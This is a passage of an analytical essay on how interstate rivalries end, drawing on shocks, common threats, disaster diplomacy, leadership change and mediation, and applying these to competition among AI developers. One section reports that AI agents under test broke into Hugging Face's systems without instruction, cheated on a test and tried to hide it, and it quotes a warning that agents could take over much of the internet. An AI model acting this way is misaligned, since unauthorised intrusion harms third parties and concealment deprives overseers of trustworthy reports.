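According to the lock-in account, only a major disruption can end a rivalry. The disruption usually proposed is a political shock, which is a sudden, large change in the rivals' surroundings or domestic politics.

Goertz and Diehl (1995) compared the dates of five types of shock with the dates on which enduring rivalries began and ended. Two of these, world wars and shifts in the international distribution of power, affect many states at once. The other three, transfers of territory, civil wars and the independence of new states, mostly affect the countries directly involved. Goertz and Diehl also used event history analysis, which estimates hazard rates. They concluded that shocks are a "modest necessary condition" for rivalries both to begin and to end. World wars, civil wars and national independence had the strongest effects.

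A shock can therefore help end a rivalry or start one, and the same shock may do both. The last militarized dispute between France and Germany came in 1945, the year Thompson and Dreyer give for the start of the American-Soviet rivalry.

### How little a necessary condition predicts

A necessary condition is one without which the outcome doesn't happen. Strictly, that allows no exceptions, so a "modest" necessary condition presumably allows a few. Even a strictly necessary condition is little help in predicting what will happen next, because it can be present without the outcome, as oxygen usually is without fire.

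The rivalry between India and Pakistan survived at least three of the five types of shock in 1971 alone. That year, a civil war in Pakistan drew in India and ended with the independence of Bangladesh, which had held more than half of Pakistan's population.

Suppose that shocks of any type hit a pair of rivals at random, once every ten years on average, and that a researcher links a shock to any ending in the ten years after it. Even if shocks had no effect, about 63 percent of endings would follow one within ten years, because that is the chance that any ten-year period contains at least one shock. With a three-year window, the figure would be about 26 percent. Counting only world wars, almost a fifth of the years from 1816 to 1992 fall between the start of a war and ten years after its end.

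Now suppose that shocks do matter, and that 90 percent of endings fall inside the ten-year window. If the overall hazard rate is 3 percent a year, the rates inside and outside the window are

$$\frac{0.90 \times 0.03}{0.63} \approx 4.3\% \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{0.10 \times 0.03}{0.37} \approx 0.8\%$$

That is a fivefold difference, but a rivalry that has just had a shock still has roughly a 65 percent chance of surviving the next ten years. A forecaster who predicted the end of a rivalry after every shock would be wrong about two times in three, even though nine in ten endings follow a shock.

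The way researchers date endings is another difficulty. A rule that dates a rivalry's end to its last dispute will place many endings inside the world wars, because a world war consists of many militarized disputes and the countries that fought in it may then go a long time without another. Under such a rule, the shock and the ending are partly the same event. Thompson and Dreyer date the end of the Franco-German rivalry to 1955, which only just falls within a ten-year window after the Second World War.

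Nor does every ending that follows a shock involve a reconciliation. Austria's rivalry with France stopped in 1918, when Austria-Hungary fell apart.

### Threats from outside

A common enemy is a more specific explanation than a shock, and it comes with a mechanism. Bennett (1996), in *Security, bargaining, and the end of interstate rivalry*, argues that a rivalry ends when the leaders of both states are willing to accept some settlement at the same time. A military threat from a third party should make them more willing, since neither wants to face two enemies at once. Bennett tested this on rivalries from 1816 to 1988 and found that they were more likely to end when there were outside military threats or when the disputed issue was of low importance. Neither the balance of power between the rivals nor a war between them made a difference, so the study doesn't support the idea that rivals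 have to fight a war before they can make peace.

A shared threat raises the chance of a settlement much more than a threat to one side does, because both leaders must be willing to settle at the same time. Suppose each leader is willing in one year out of five, independently of the other. Both are then willing in 4 percent of years. A threat that doubles how often only one leader is willing raises this to 8 percent, while a threat that does so for both raises it to 16 percent.

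The United States and China are probably the best-known example. By the early 1970s both governments regarded the Soviet Union as a danger. On Thompson and Dreyer's list, their first rivalry ends in 1972, the year Richard Nixon went to Beijing, and their second starts in 1996, five years after the Soviet Union dissolved. These dates fit the idea that countries reconciled by a common enemy may become rivals again once that enemy is gone. But one pair can't establish a rule, and the two countries had other causes of friction in the 1990s, including Taiwan.

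Two years after this study, Bennett's *Integrating and Testing Models of Rivalry Duration* tested shocks and security concerns in one model with regime change, democracy, democratization and the importance of the disputed issue. Researchers had until then mostly examined shocks, security and domestic politics separately, which is risky because these things tend to happen together. A world war moves borders, brings down governments and produces new enemies, and in a test that includes only the war, the effects of these changes will look like effects of the war itself. In the combined model, domestic politics and the issue mattered most. The results for shocks and security were unstable, which weakens Goertz and Diehl's finding as well as Bennett's own earlier one about outside threats.

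The joint test is less damaging to the shock argument than it looks, though. If a shock ends a rivalry by bringing down a government, the effect will be attributed to the change of government in a model that includes both, and the shock will seem to have done little. France made peace with a new German state after 1945, but that state would not have existed without the war. The same problem applies to new leaders, who can themselves be treated as domestic shocks. The dependence on measurement is the more serious problem, because a finding that holds under only one particular measure is of little use to someone applying it to a new kind of rival.

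### Earthquakes

Wars and revolutions make poor experiments because the rivals often help to cause them. Earthquakes are better because foreign policy doesn't affect when they strike. In a small literature on "disaster diplomacy", researchers study whether natural disasters lead hostile governments to cooperate. Their favourite case is Greece and Turkey in 1999.

On August 17, 1999, an earthquake near İzmit killed more than 17,000 people in Turkey by the official count. Greece, which had nearly clashed with Turkey over two uninhabited islets three years earlier, quickly sent rescue workers. When a smaller earthquake hit Athens on September 7 and killed 143 people, Turkish rescuers went to Greece. Newspapers in each country wrote warmly about the other. In December, Greece dropped its objection to Turkey becoming a candidate for European Union membership.

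Greece and Turkey had begun to reconcile before the earthquake. In February 1999 Turkish agents captured the Kurdish rebel leader Abdullah Öcalan, who had been hiding at the Greek ambassador's residence in Nairobi. The scandal forced out the Greek foreign minister. His successor, George Papandreou, exchanged letters with his Turkish counterpart, İsmail Cem, in the spring and early summer, and by July their officials were discussing tourism, trade and the environment. The earthquake came several weeks later. It probably made the policy much more popular, and so safer for the two ministers to pursue.

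This agrees with Ilan Kelman's conclusion from many such cases in *Disaster Diplomacy* (2012) that disasters can speed up diplomacy already under way but do not produce lasting diplomacy on their own. India and Pakistan had been negotiating for more than a year when an earthquake devastated Kashmir in October 2005. They opened several crossing points on the line dividing the territory, but Pakistan would not accept Indian military helicopters with Indian crews. Their talks broke down after gunmen from Pakistan attacked Mumbai in 2008.

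The thaw between Greece and Turkey eased their rivalry for a time but did not end it. The governments never settled their claims in the Aegean Sea. In 2006 a Greek and a Turkish fighter jet collided while one was intercepting the other, and the Greek pilot was killed. In 2020 a Greek and a Turkish warship collided during a dispute over gas exploration.

### The Hugging Face incident

AI developers had their closest equivalent to an earthquake in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that AI agents it was testing, systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, had broken into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody had asked the agents to attack it. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that roughly 700 agents had taken part over six days, not the one or two first assumed, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging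 Face in hacking incident* (2026). METR's president told a Senate hearing that they were among about 10,000 agents that OpenAI had launched in a test of cybersecurity skills. He added that agents had cheated on the test and spent days trying to hide it, according to Liu's *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (2026).

Anthropic had a similar though less severe problem, and the two companies' announcements came about a week apart. Both paused some of their tests.

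Public alarm followed in September. On September 8 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both companies, said he was resigning from Anthropic because the two were "gambling with our lives". His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). Two days later Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, opened an investigation into OpenAI, and Senator Chris Van Hollen, a Democrat, asked the company to give federal cybersecurity agencies information about its models' risks. ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026) links the senators' actions to both the incident and Coxon's resignation. On September 12 the four biggest AI developers all endorsed slower development within a nine-hour span, according to Berkowitz's *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026).

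Some of the cooperation began before the loudest alarm, as it did between Greece and Turkey, so these dates don't form a simple chain of causes. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said in mid-September that the company's safety talks with Anthropic and Google had been going on for several weeks, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Says It’s Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). By his account, the talks began before the resignation, though quite possibly after the incident. In an article published on July 14, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had proposed a body to test frontier models across the industry. That month, 1,171 employees of frontier developers also signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the American government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately slowing AI development. Their stated worry was that AI would soon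 automate AI research, and the statement does not mention Hugging Face.

So the resignation can't have started the talks. At most, it made the leaders of these companies more willing to say in public what some of them were already discussing in private. The incident itself is a more plausible cause. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei gives it as one of two reasons for wanting to slow down. The other is that since about the summer, AI has been helping to build its successors at a much faster rate. This is his own account of his conduct, and the chief executive of a company under public attack has reasons to present himself well, but it is still the most direct evidence available of what the incident changed.

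### Whether it counts as a political shock

The incident doesn't count as a shock by Goertz and Diehl's list. It wasn't a war, and it didn't move a border, create a state or change the balance of power among the developers. Amodei writes that it hurt nobody and did minimal economic damage. He worries that more capable agents with the same faults could do far more damage, and he estimates that it will be six to twelve months before a group of them could take over much of the internet.

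These incidents mostly changed people's beliefs about a danger that already existed. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, called them "warning shots" at the Senate hearing. The phrase fits because a warning shot only gives information, whereas the shocks in the data on states destroyed armies and governments whether or not anyone drew the right lesson.

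Stretching the definition of a shock to include a sudden change of beliefs makes some sense, because Thompson's strategic rivalries consist of beliefs. But unlike a fixed list of types, the wider definition would let an observer wait to see whether the developers cooperate and call the incident a shock only if they do, which would make the theory impossible to refute.

The acceleration of AI research, Amodei's other reason, is a stronger candidate for a shock. If it is as large as he believes, it changes every developer's circumstances and may shift their relative power. But it doesn't obviously favour cooperation. A company that thinks its lead could soon become permanent has new reasons both to be cautious and to hurry, and Goertz and Diehl found that shocks begin rivalries as well as end them.

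Congress's reaction was similarly divided. Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, describes several bipartisan efforts in the week after the warnings, including a push by Hawley and Senator Richard Blumenthal for a vote on a federal programme to assess AI systems. However, the Speaker signalled that the House would do nothing before a six-week recess, and President Trump called the idea of AI taking over the world a hoax. The headline of Gold and Wu's *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (2026) is a fair summary of this reaction, which fell short of a large change in domestic politics.

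### Which threat the developers share

The outside threats Bennett studied were the armies of third parties. AI developers have three possible counterparts: AI itself, regulation and China. Developers would probably respond differently to each.

Amodei treats the danger as coming from AI. He says that every frontier developer should act as if the Hugging Face incident had happened to it, though he could easily have treated the incident as a rival's embarrassment. But AI is an unusual common enemy because the developers make it themselves. France and Britain could unite against Germany before 1914 without giving up anything they were making, whereas AI developers would have to slow down the work their investors are paying for. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* similarly argues that the industry's competing incentives could make a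 slowdown unlikely.

The threat of regulation is more like an outside enemy, and it grew after the incident. At the hearing, Hawley proposed making developers pay for the damage their systems cause. On September 29, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI, asking a California court to bar the company's agents from entering other people's computers without permission. OpenAI said the suit had no merit. Senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill to pause advanced AI development until a federal regulator had set safety rules. A cynic would say the companies cooperated to get milder rules than these.

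The evidence for the cynical reading is mixed. Gold and Wu describe OpenAI as the strongest supporter of talks in the Senate Commerce Committee on a bipartisan bill. A company that wanted no law at all would not do this, though it might well do so to prevent a harsher one. A better test is whether the companies lose interest when regulation becomes less likely. They did not stop after Trump's dismissal on September 14, although it would have been a convenient moment. But regulation was still possible. Rep. Ted Lieu, for example, was already urging Democratic leaders to create a committee on AI if they won the House.

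China is a common threat to American developers, as the Soviet Union once was to Washington and Beijing, and it could well bring those developers together. But companies that fear losing to China have as much reason to refuse any limit on speed as they do to share information about security. "If we pause, we're not going to see China pause," Senator Joni Ernst said at the hearing. Senator Ruben Gallego doubted this, since a government that restricts the internet so severely seems unlikely to let AI agents operate freely in its own economy. His argument about what Beijing would tolerate at home is plausible, but it doesn't show that Beijing would slow the development of stronger models.

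Of these threats, only AI could be common to the American and Chinese governments, because China is one of the two rivals and American regulation is a threat to companies. Bennett's finding would apply to the two countries only if both feared AI more than they feared each other at the same time. The senators at the hearing disagreed even about whether Americans should fear AI or China more.

### How quickly the effect fades

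A common threat can stop uniting rivals within a few years, as happened with the United States and China, and sympathy after a disaster usually fades faster. Joakim Kreutz's *From Tremors to Talks* (2012) found that governments and separatist rebels were more likely to begin talks or agree to a ceasefire after a natural disaster, but found much less evidence that they went on to sign peace agreements. Those were civil conflicts, not rivalries between states, but a settlement still requires much more than the brief goodwill that can start talks.

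Congress has a mixed record of acting on alarm. Solender points out that crises are now the most common occasion for the two parties to work together, and cites three laws, on infrastructure, semiconductors and gun safety, passed after the Covid pandemic began and a mob attacked the Capitol on January 6, 2021. The first two are weak examples because they passed ten and about nineteen months after the attack, long enough for the window problem to return. The gun law fits better, but it followed a different shock, a school shooting in Uvalde, Texas, a month earlier. Amid earlier concern about AI, a Senate working group recommended in 2024 that the country spend at least $32 billion on AI and safeguards, but Congress did little to follow up, according to ABC News.

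Time windows are an even bigger problem in AI than among states, because alarming events happen so often. If a notable incident, resignation or warning occurs every two months on average, 78 percent of all days fall within three months after one. An agreement between developers would therefore probably come soon after an event that looks like its cause, whether or not it was.

The developers' own behaviour is a better guide than the news. In August Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, compared the mood among them to a motor race under a yellow flag, with everyone holding position, but noted that no formal agreement required it. Without an agreement, a lull can end whenever one company decides to release a model. The subject outlasted most news stories and was still under discussion in December, when Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the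 Frontier Essay*, reviewed a new essay in which Amodei set out principles for legislation, including a speed limit on AI that improves itself. Greece and Turkey took about as long, from the first earthquake to December 1999, to reach the most important concession of their thaw, and the disputes they had not settled by then remained twenty years later.

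## New leaders, and leaders who change their minds

George Papandreou became Greece's foreign minister after a scandal forced out his predecessor, and within months Greece and Turkey were talking. The new minister may deserve the credit, but "leadership change" can also mean a new regime or governing coalition behind whoever holds office, or a sitting leader who comes to see the rival differently. Waiting for the next election makes sense only if a new person is enough to change the relationship.

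The effect of a new leader is easily confused with that of a leader who changes his mind, as the case of Egypt shows. Goldfien (2025), in *To Agree or Not to Agree*, attributes Egypt's peace with Israel partly to a new leader. Gamal Abdel Nasser, a hard-liner, died in 1970, and his vice president, Anwar Sadat, who wanted a compromise, succeeded him. In Cox's account, the policy had begun to shift under Nasser, who pushed his more hard-line opponents out of the government after the defeat of 1967. The two accounts agree about what Sadat did but not about whether the change started with him.

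### New people and new regimes

Most of the statistical evidence is about regimes. *Democracy, regime change, and rivalry termination* (Bennett 1996) estimated hazard rates for two lists of rivalries between 1816 and 1988, and found strong evidence that a change of regime makes a rivalry more likely to end. The evidence for democracy was somewhat weaker, and democracy seemed to help only when both rivals were democratic. The process of becoming democratic made little difference. Cox notes that regime change was also one of the strongest influences in Bennett's combined test of 1998.

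Saunders (2023), in *A certain gamble*, studied rivalries that ended between 1919 and 2010 and separated changes in a state's institutions from changes in who runs it. Institutional reform in one rival made an ending more likely, regardless of what the two sides were fighting about or whether the reform led towards democracy, autocracy or neither. Irregular changes of leader, such as coups, had no effect, nor did changes in the coalition supporting the leader. Saunders reasons that a friendly new leader may be insincere or may not last, whereas new institutions are visible to the rival and hard to undo.

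Rooney (2018), in *Sources of Leader Support and Interstate Rivalry*, found the opposite about coalitions. When the groups that keep a leader in office change, the chance that the rivalry ends rises "dramatically". Rooney separated coalitions from institutions and found that each had its own effect, so Saunders's complaint that earlier researchers confused the two can't fully explain the disagreement. The results may also differ because the studies cover different periods, use different lists of rivalries or code coalitions differently.

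Studies also disagree about which direction of regime change ends rivalries. Tang, in *Regime Change and Conflict Recidivism*, found that between 1816 and 2001 moves towards democracy, but not towards autocracy, ended rivalries. This contradicts Saunders on autocracy and Bennett on democratization. The safest conclusion is that a large change in how a state is governed makes a rivalry more likely to end, though its effect is hard to separate from the effect of the war or economic collapse that often causes it.

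There is little evidence that a new leader alone helps end a rivalry, and what there is is fairly discouraging. Saunders's result covers only irregular changes, not ordinary elections. *Same as the Old Boss?*, an article on leadership turnover, argues that new leaders have reasons to bluff about their resolve, which can raise the risk of war. The new leader also may not be a dove. *The Relationships between Political Survival and Crisis Initiation* reports that when a crisis is likely, hawks are less likely than doves to lose office, and successors tend to be more hawkish.

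### How an incumbent changes course

A leader already in office needs a reason to reconsider and enough power to act on it. Clary (2015), in *The politics of peace*, studied both using data on more than 100 strategic rivalries since the Second World War, 67 of which had ended. Rivalries were more than three times as likely to end when a leader faced an economic crisis and no "veto players", meaning people inside the government who could block a new policy. If a rivalry had a 4.5 percent chance of ending each year under these conditions and a 1.5 percent chance otherwise, about 21 percent of rivalries would end within five years under these conditions and 7 percent otherwise, so most would survive either way.

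Leaders in India and Pakistan have had reason to make peace but not the power to do it. According to Clary (2014), *The Difficult Politics of Peace and the India-Pakistan Rivalry*, economic downturns prompt attempts at reconciliation, but hard-liners sabotage them or leaders abandon them for fear of the hard-liners. In February 1999, for example, the prime ministers signed a declaration in Lahore while Pakistani soldiers were moving into positions on the Indian side of the Line of Control in Kashmir, and by May the two countries were fighting.

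Rasler, Thompson and Ganguly put the steps in order in *How Rivalries End*. They examined 32 attempts to de-escalate strategic rivalries in ten trouble spots, including Egypt and Israel and the two Koreas. Their model runs roughly as follows, with Egypt and Israel as the illustration:

1. A shock breaks the habit of carrying on as before. Egypt lost the Sinai Peninsula in 1967, and its early successes in the war of 1973 shook Israel's belief that it was invulnerable.
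2. Leaders revise what they expect from the rival. They come to see it as less threatening, or decide that they can't win at a price worth paying.
3. Someone with enough authority acts on the new expectations, as Sadat did when he flew to Jerusalem in November 1977.
4. The other side responds in kind. Menachem Begin, Israel's prime minister, offered to withdraw from most of the Sinai.
5. Both sides keep reinforcing the change. Egypt and Israel signed a treaty in 1979, and Israel completed its withdrawal in 1982, after Sadat's death.

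In the model, four more steps must follow a shock before relations improve lastingly, so a shock by itself predicts little. If each of those steps had a 70 percent chance of following the one before, only 24 percent of shocks would lead to a lasting improvement.

Rasler and Thompson report that the successful attempts shared a pattern of shocks, changed perceptions, positive responses to conciliatory signals and continued effort. Including failures strengthens their study, because a pattern found by studying only successes might be just as common in failures. But the fit is partly built into the model, since de-escalation largely consists of positive responses and continued effort. The earlier steps are more informative but prone to hindsight bias, because a historian who knows that two states made peace will probably find a moment when somebody's expectations changed.

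### Gorbachev and the Soviet economy

The Soviet Union changed leaders three times between November 1982 and March 1985, as Leonid Brezhnev, Yuri Andropov and Konstantin Chernenko died in turn. Only the last successor, Mikhail Gorbachev, transformed relations with the West. Economic growth had already slowed under his predecessors, from around 5 percent a year in the 1960s to around 2 percent in the early 1980s, by the CIA's estimates.

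In *Power, Globalization, and the End of the Cold War* (2000), Brooks and Wohlforth argued that this kind of pressure mattered much more than scholars had thought. Western companies were increasingly spreading production and research across borders, and the Soviet bloc was largely shut out. On this view, almost any Soviet leader would eventually have had to cut the cost of competing with the West. Many had credited the end of the Cold War to Gorbachev's "new thinking", which rejected the idea that conflict between capitalism and communism was inevitable, but Brooks and Wohlforth saw these ideas as partly a response to the need to cut costs.

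The trouble with the economic argument is that leaders can respond to slow growth in different ways. Andropov responded with a campaign for discipline at work. North Korea has been far worse off for decades without giving up its rivalry with the South. The Soviet economy was also still growing when Gorbachev took over. Its collapse at the end of the decade came after many of his biggest concessions and resulted partly from his own reforms. In *From Old Thinking to New Thinking in Qualitative Research*, a reply to their critics, Brooks and Wohlforth returned to the question of whether there was a hard-line alternative.

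The slowdown wasn't a secret either. *Assessing Soviet Economic Performance During the Cold War* (2018) questions the long-held scholarly view that Western economists and the CIA failed to see where the Soviet economy was heading. Someone with exact growth figures in 1984 would still have had little basis for predicting what Moscow did five years later.

Goldfien has good evidence that the individual leader matters, because much of it dates from before Gorbachev held power. Gorbachev regarded the 1979 invasion of Afghanistan as a mistake from the start, and in 1984 he told Margaret Thatcher that the arms race had to stop. Once in office, he replaced the veteran foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, and surrounded himself with officials who favoured cooperation. These changes removed the officials whom Clary's theory would call veto players. The American-Soviet rivalry is one of Clary's four detailed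 cases.

Economic decline probably explains why Soviet leaders wanted relief, and perhaps why they chose a younger reformer. Gorbachev himself better explains how far and how fast the policy went, above all the refusal to use force when communist governments fell in Eastern Europe in 1989. The causes are hard to separate more exactly because the case fits nearly every theory. The Soviet Union had a new leader, but Ronald Reagan, an incumbent, also changed course, calling publicly for dialogue in January 1984, over a year before Gorbachev took office. Soviet institutions changed as well, with the first contested elections in generations in March 1989.

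Reagan's reputation as a hawk also mattered. Voters may suspect that a dove would want an agreement under any circumstances, but they assume a hawk who proposes one has a good reason. In Kenneth Schultz's model, which Cox reviews, a "moderate hawk" is therefore the leader most likely to start a lasting peace. Richard Nixon made this argument in practical terms in July 1986, when he urged Gorbachev to deal with Reagan rather than wait for someone softer.

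Goldfien adds that this advantage depends on elections. An autocrat doesn't have to persuade voters, so a dovish one can act without that constraint, and the best pairing is a hawk in a democracy with a dove in an autocracy. Reagan and Gorbachev fit this pattern, as do Begin and Sadat, but those are only two successes, and Goldfien leaves a count of all rivalries to later research. Dovish autocrats are also less safe than the theory might suggest. Islamist soldiers killed Sadat in 1981, and hard-liners tried to overthrow Gorbachev in 1991. For the United States and China, the argument implies that an American president known for toughness could most easily win support for an agreement at home, but would still need a willing counterpart in Beijing.

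### What happens to leaders who move first

*When Doves Cry* (Colaresi 2004) studied leaders of rival states from 1950 to 1990 and found that those who offered cooperation that the rival did not return were more likely to lose power than those who took a harder line. Colaresi describes this as strong evidence that being a dove in a rivalry hurts a leader electorally. In a later book, *Scare Tactics*, he attributes part of the effect to "rivalry outbidding", in which politicians who benefit from fear of the enemy compete to be the least accommodating.

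A third factor could explain some of the relationship. Clary and Cox both find that leaders turn conciliatory when things are going badly, which is also when they are more likely to lose their jobs. Researchers can adjust for a recession more easily than for a general sense that the government is failing.

If the finding holds, the risk a leader takes by making the first offer depends on how the rival answers. Suppose a leader has a 10 percent chance of losing office in a given year, and an ignored offer doubles it. Making the offer then adds an average of 3 percentage points of risk if the leader sees a 70 percent chance of a good answer, and 8 points if the leader sees a 20 percent chance. A leader who distrusts the rival may therefore stay silent even when both countries would gain from a deal, and the rival will see the silence as hostility. A government that receives an offer also has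 a reason to answer quickly, because if it waits, it may have to deal with the dove's replacement.

### Who can remove the head of an AI company

A chief executive can lose the support of the board, the investors or the staff, much as a politician can lose an election. This risk varies widely among frontier developers. Mark Zuckerberg has a majority of the votes at Meta, so the other shareholders can't remove him. Musk controls SpaceX and therefore xAI. At Anthropic, a trust whose members have no financial stake in the company can choose a majority of the board. OpenAI's board answers to a nonprofit foundation, and Altman has never had a founder's block of votes.

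OpenAI's board dismissed Altman on November 17, 2023, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. The directors then approached Amodei about replacing him and merging OpenAI with Anthropic, according to press reports at the time. Amodei declined. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to follow Altman to Microsoft, which had offered them jobs. Many of them had been expecting to sell shares at a valuation of about $86 billion. Within five days the company had agreed to take Altman back. Three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board.

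Replacing Sam Altman might have ended the rivalry between OpenAI and Anthropic by merging the two companies. The attempt failed because the board had the legal power to choose a chief executive but could not enforce its choice. Employees and Microsoft were the veto players, though neither had a vote on the board. The episode also made Altman harder to remove, since any later board knows what happened to the one that tried.

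Google DeepMind's change of leadership was much quieter. On August 5, 2026, Alphabet, Google's parent company, announced that Hassabis was stepping down as chief executive to become DeepMind's chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist. Koray Kavukcuoglu, DeepMind's chief technology officer, took over daily operations as a senior vice president reporting to Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. According to *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (Nolan, 2026), the change formalised Hassabis's shift away from day-to-day management. It came while Google's next flagship model was months behind schedule and senior researchers were leaving for OpenAI and Anthropic. A manager who takes over in those circumstances has an obvious reason to show that the company can still compete, much as new heads of state have reason to look resolute.

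The change also makes it clearer whose promise would count. Kavukcuoglu doesn't have a stand-alone chief executive's title, so a commitment to slow down would presumably need Pichai's approval. Jeff Dean, who was leaving his post as Google's chief scientist to start a company, told the *New York Times* that being outside a public company gives a team room to make decisions that aren't purely in its financial interest. The same concern applies to OpenAI and Anthropic as they prepare to sell shares. The doves Colaresi describes lost office when their offers went unanswered. Similarly, a chief executive who slows down alone will have to explain the lost revenue to shareholders.

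Founder control reduces this risk. Zuckerberg or Musk could withstand an unanswered offer better than Altman could, much as Sadat could ignore his ministers' resignations. But founder control equally protects a founder who wants to keep fighting, and Musk's record with OpenAI suggests that this is the more immediate concern.

### Feud or market

OpenAI and Google compete as directly as any two developers, but without a personal feud between their leaders. Google's management declared a "code red" over ChatGPT in December 2022, and Altman declared one at OpenAI over Google's models three years later. But the two companies have exchanged few of the lawsuits, accusations and mocking advertisements that mark OpenAI's relations with Musk and Anthropic, where the leaders once worked together and fell out. This comparison covers only a handful of pairs, but it suggests that old quarrels account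 for much of the open hostility between developers, and that commercial pressure accounts for most of their hurry.

A new chief executive could therefore achieve about as much as a reconciliation between Altman and Amodei would. The accusations might stop, and safety staff at the two companies might find it easier to talk, but the companies would probably keep rushing.

The companies' recent turn towards caution didn't depend on new leaders. Altman and Amodei had run their companies for years when they endorsed slower development in September 2026, so they are closer to Reagan in 1984 than to Gorbachev. Google offers a small test of whether cooperation depends on a particular leader staying. Hassabis stepped back three weeks after proposing an industry testing body, but according to OpenAI, Google was still in the safety talks in mid-September. However, he remained chairman, so his influence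 may not have fallen much.

If Saunders is right about states, changes in a company's rules should reassure competitors more than a friendlier chief executive would, provided the rules are hard to reverse. Early in 2026, Anthropic loosened its own commitment to pause development, while led by the same chief executive who had introduced it. By contrast, when OpenAI restructured in October 2025, it agreed with Delaware's attorney general that a safety committee of its nonprofit parent would keep the power to halt a release, so Altman's successor could not remove that power just by deciding to.

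## Mediators, guarantors and governments

OpenAI's agreement with Delaware's attorney general is harder to break because an outsider is party to it. Rival states also bring in outsiders to make promises last, but these outsiders can do different jobs. A mediator helps two sides reach an agreement, for example by carrying messages or drafting terms. An inspector checks whether they are keeping it, and a guarantor deters them from breaking it.

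One country can serve as mediator, inspector and guarantor at once, but each role requires something different. A mediator must be acceptable to both sides and may have no power. An inspector needs access. A guarantor needs power and must still be willing to use it years later, when its own voters may have lost interest.

Peru and Ecuador made peace in 1998, more than fifty years after other countries first guaranteed their border agreement. They had signed it after a war in 1941, and Argentina, Brazil, Chile and the United States promised to uphold it. Ecuador declared it void in 1960, and the two armies fought again in 1981 and 1995. The four guarantors then sent military observers to separate the forces. In 1998, when talks stalled over the last stretch of border, the two presidents asked the guarantors to decide it, and both congresses agreed to accept the decision before seeing it. Peru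 got the border it claimed, and Ecuador got a square kilometre of land on the Peruvian side as private property. Because neither president had to propose these terms, it was more difficult for hard-liners to accuse either of surrender.

### What mediation achieves

Jacob Bercovitch and Paul Diehl examined mediation in rivalries since 1945 in *Conflict Management of Enduring Rivalries* (1997). Mediators intervened more often in enduring rivalries than in shorter conflicts. But Bercovitch and Diehl found little sign that mediation changed the chance of war or the severity of later disputes. At most, it delayed the next dispute. This result fits the lock-in account, which predicts that ordinary diplomacy will have little effect.

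Mediation may still help, because mediators don't choose their cases at random. Suppose there are 100 mild rivalries with a 20 percent chance of a new dispute within five years, and 100 severe ones with a 60 percent chance. Suppose also that mediation cuts each risk by a quarter, to 15 and 45 percent. If mediators take on 80 of the severe rivalries and 20 of the mild ones, 39 percent of the mediated rivalries will have a new dispute, compared with 28 percent of the others. Mediation will look harmful even though it lowered the risk in both groups.

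Gartner and Bercovitch made a similar argument in 2006 about why mediated settlements often fail quickly. Researchers can remove some of the bias by adjusting for how violent a rivalry has been, but they can't easily measure how stubborn the leaders are. There is also a bias in the other direction, because both sides usually have to accept a mediator, and those that do may already be more willing to settle. Nobody knows the net effect of these biases, so the weak results on mediation are only weak evidence against it.

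### When to step in

Mediators disagree about whether to act early, before positions harden, or late, once both sides have suffered. The political scientist William Zartman favours waiting until a conflict is "ripe", meaning that both sides are in a painful stalemate, neither expects to win, and both can see a way out. This advice is sensible but hard to test, because the most obvious sign that a conflict was ripe is that the talks succeeded. In *Moments of Opportunity* (2001), a study of mediation between enduring rivals, Michael Greig found that the conditions for short-term success differ from those for longer-lasting success, so there may be no single right moment.

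Greig and Diehl argue in *Softening Up* (2006) that earlier diplomacy, including diplomacy that fails, can make rivals more open to later attempts. In a failed round of talks, each side may still learn what the other would accept, and officials who have met once find it easier to meet again. If they are right, mediation may be worth trying even when the moment looks wrong. But a series of failures followed by a success could also occur if the early attempts did nothing and the rivals eventually tired of fighting.

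Successful inspection can also hinder a settlement. In *The Peacekeeping-Peacemaking Dilemma* (2005), Greig and Diehl found that peacekeepers tend to make diplomacy and settlement less likely, because a halt in the fighting removes the pressure to compromise. In Cyprus, United Nations troops have stood between the two communities since 1964, and the island remains divided.

### Peace under outside pressure

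Besides suggesting terms, a powerful mediator can offer money, threaten to withhold weapons, or promise protection. Kyle Beardsley found in *Agreement without Peace?* (2008) that mediation tends to help in the short run but can leave peace more fragile in the long run, especially when the mediator uses such leverage.

There are two main reasons for this. Outside pressure can produce terms that the rivals would not have chosen, and when the mediator loses interest, one of them may want to renegotiate by force. A mediator's presence can also keep each rival from learning, through bargaining or fighting, how strong and determined the other is.

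If Beardsley is right, whether pressure from a mediator appears to help can depend on how long a study follows the agreements. Suppose an agreement that two rivals reach alone has a 10 percent chance of collapsing each year. An agreement they reach under pressure has a 4 percent chance each year for the first three years, while the mediator is paying attention, and a 15 percent chance each year after that. After three years, 88 percent of the pressured agreements survive, compared with 73 percent of the others. After ten years, the figures are 28 and 35 percent.

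These numbers apply if the mediator leaves. If it keeps paying and monitoring the rivals, the later risk may never rise, but peace then depends on its continued support. Virginia Page Fortna's *Scraps of Paper?* (2003), a study of how long peace lasts after wars between states, supports lasting arrangements of this kind. It found that peace lasts longer when an agreement includes demilitarised zones, peacekeepers, joint commissions to handle disputes, or an explicit guarantee from a third party.

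### Egypt and Israel from 1973 to 1979

The United States mediated between Egypt and Israel, inspected their compliance, gave both countries aid and, to some extent, guaranteed the peace. That peace has lasted since 1979, which raises the question of how much each of these roles mattered.

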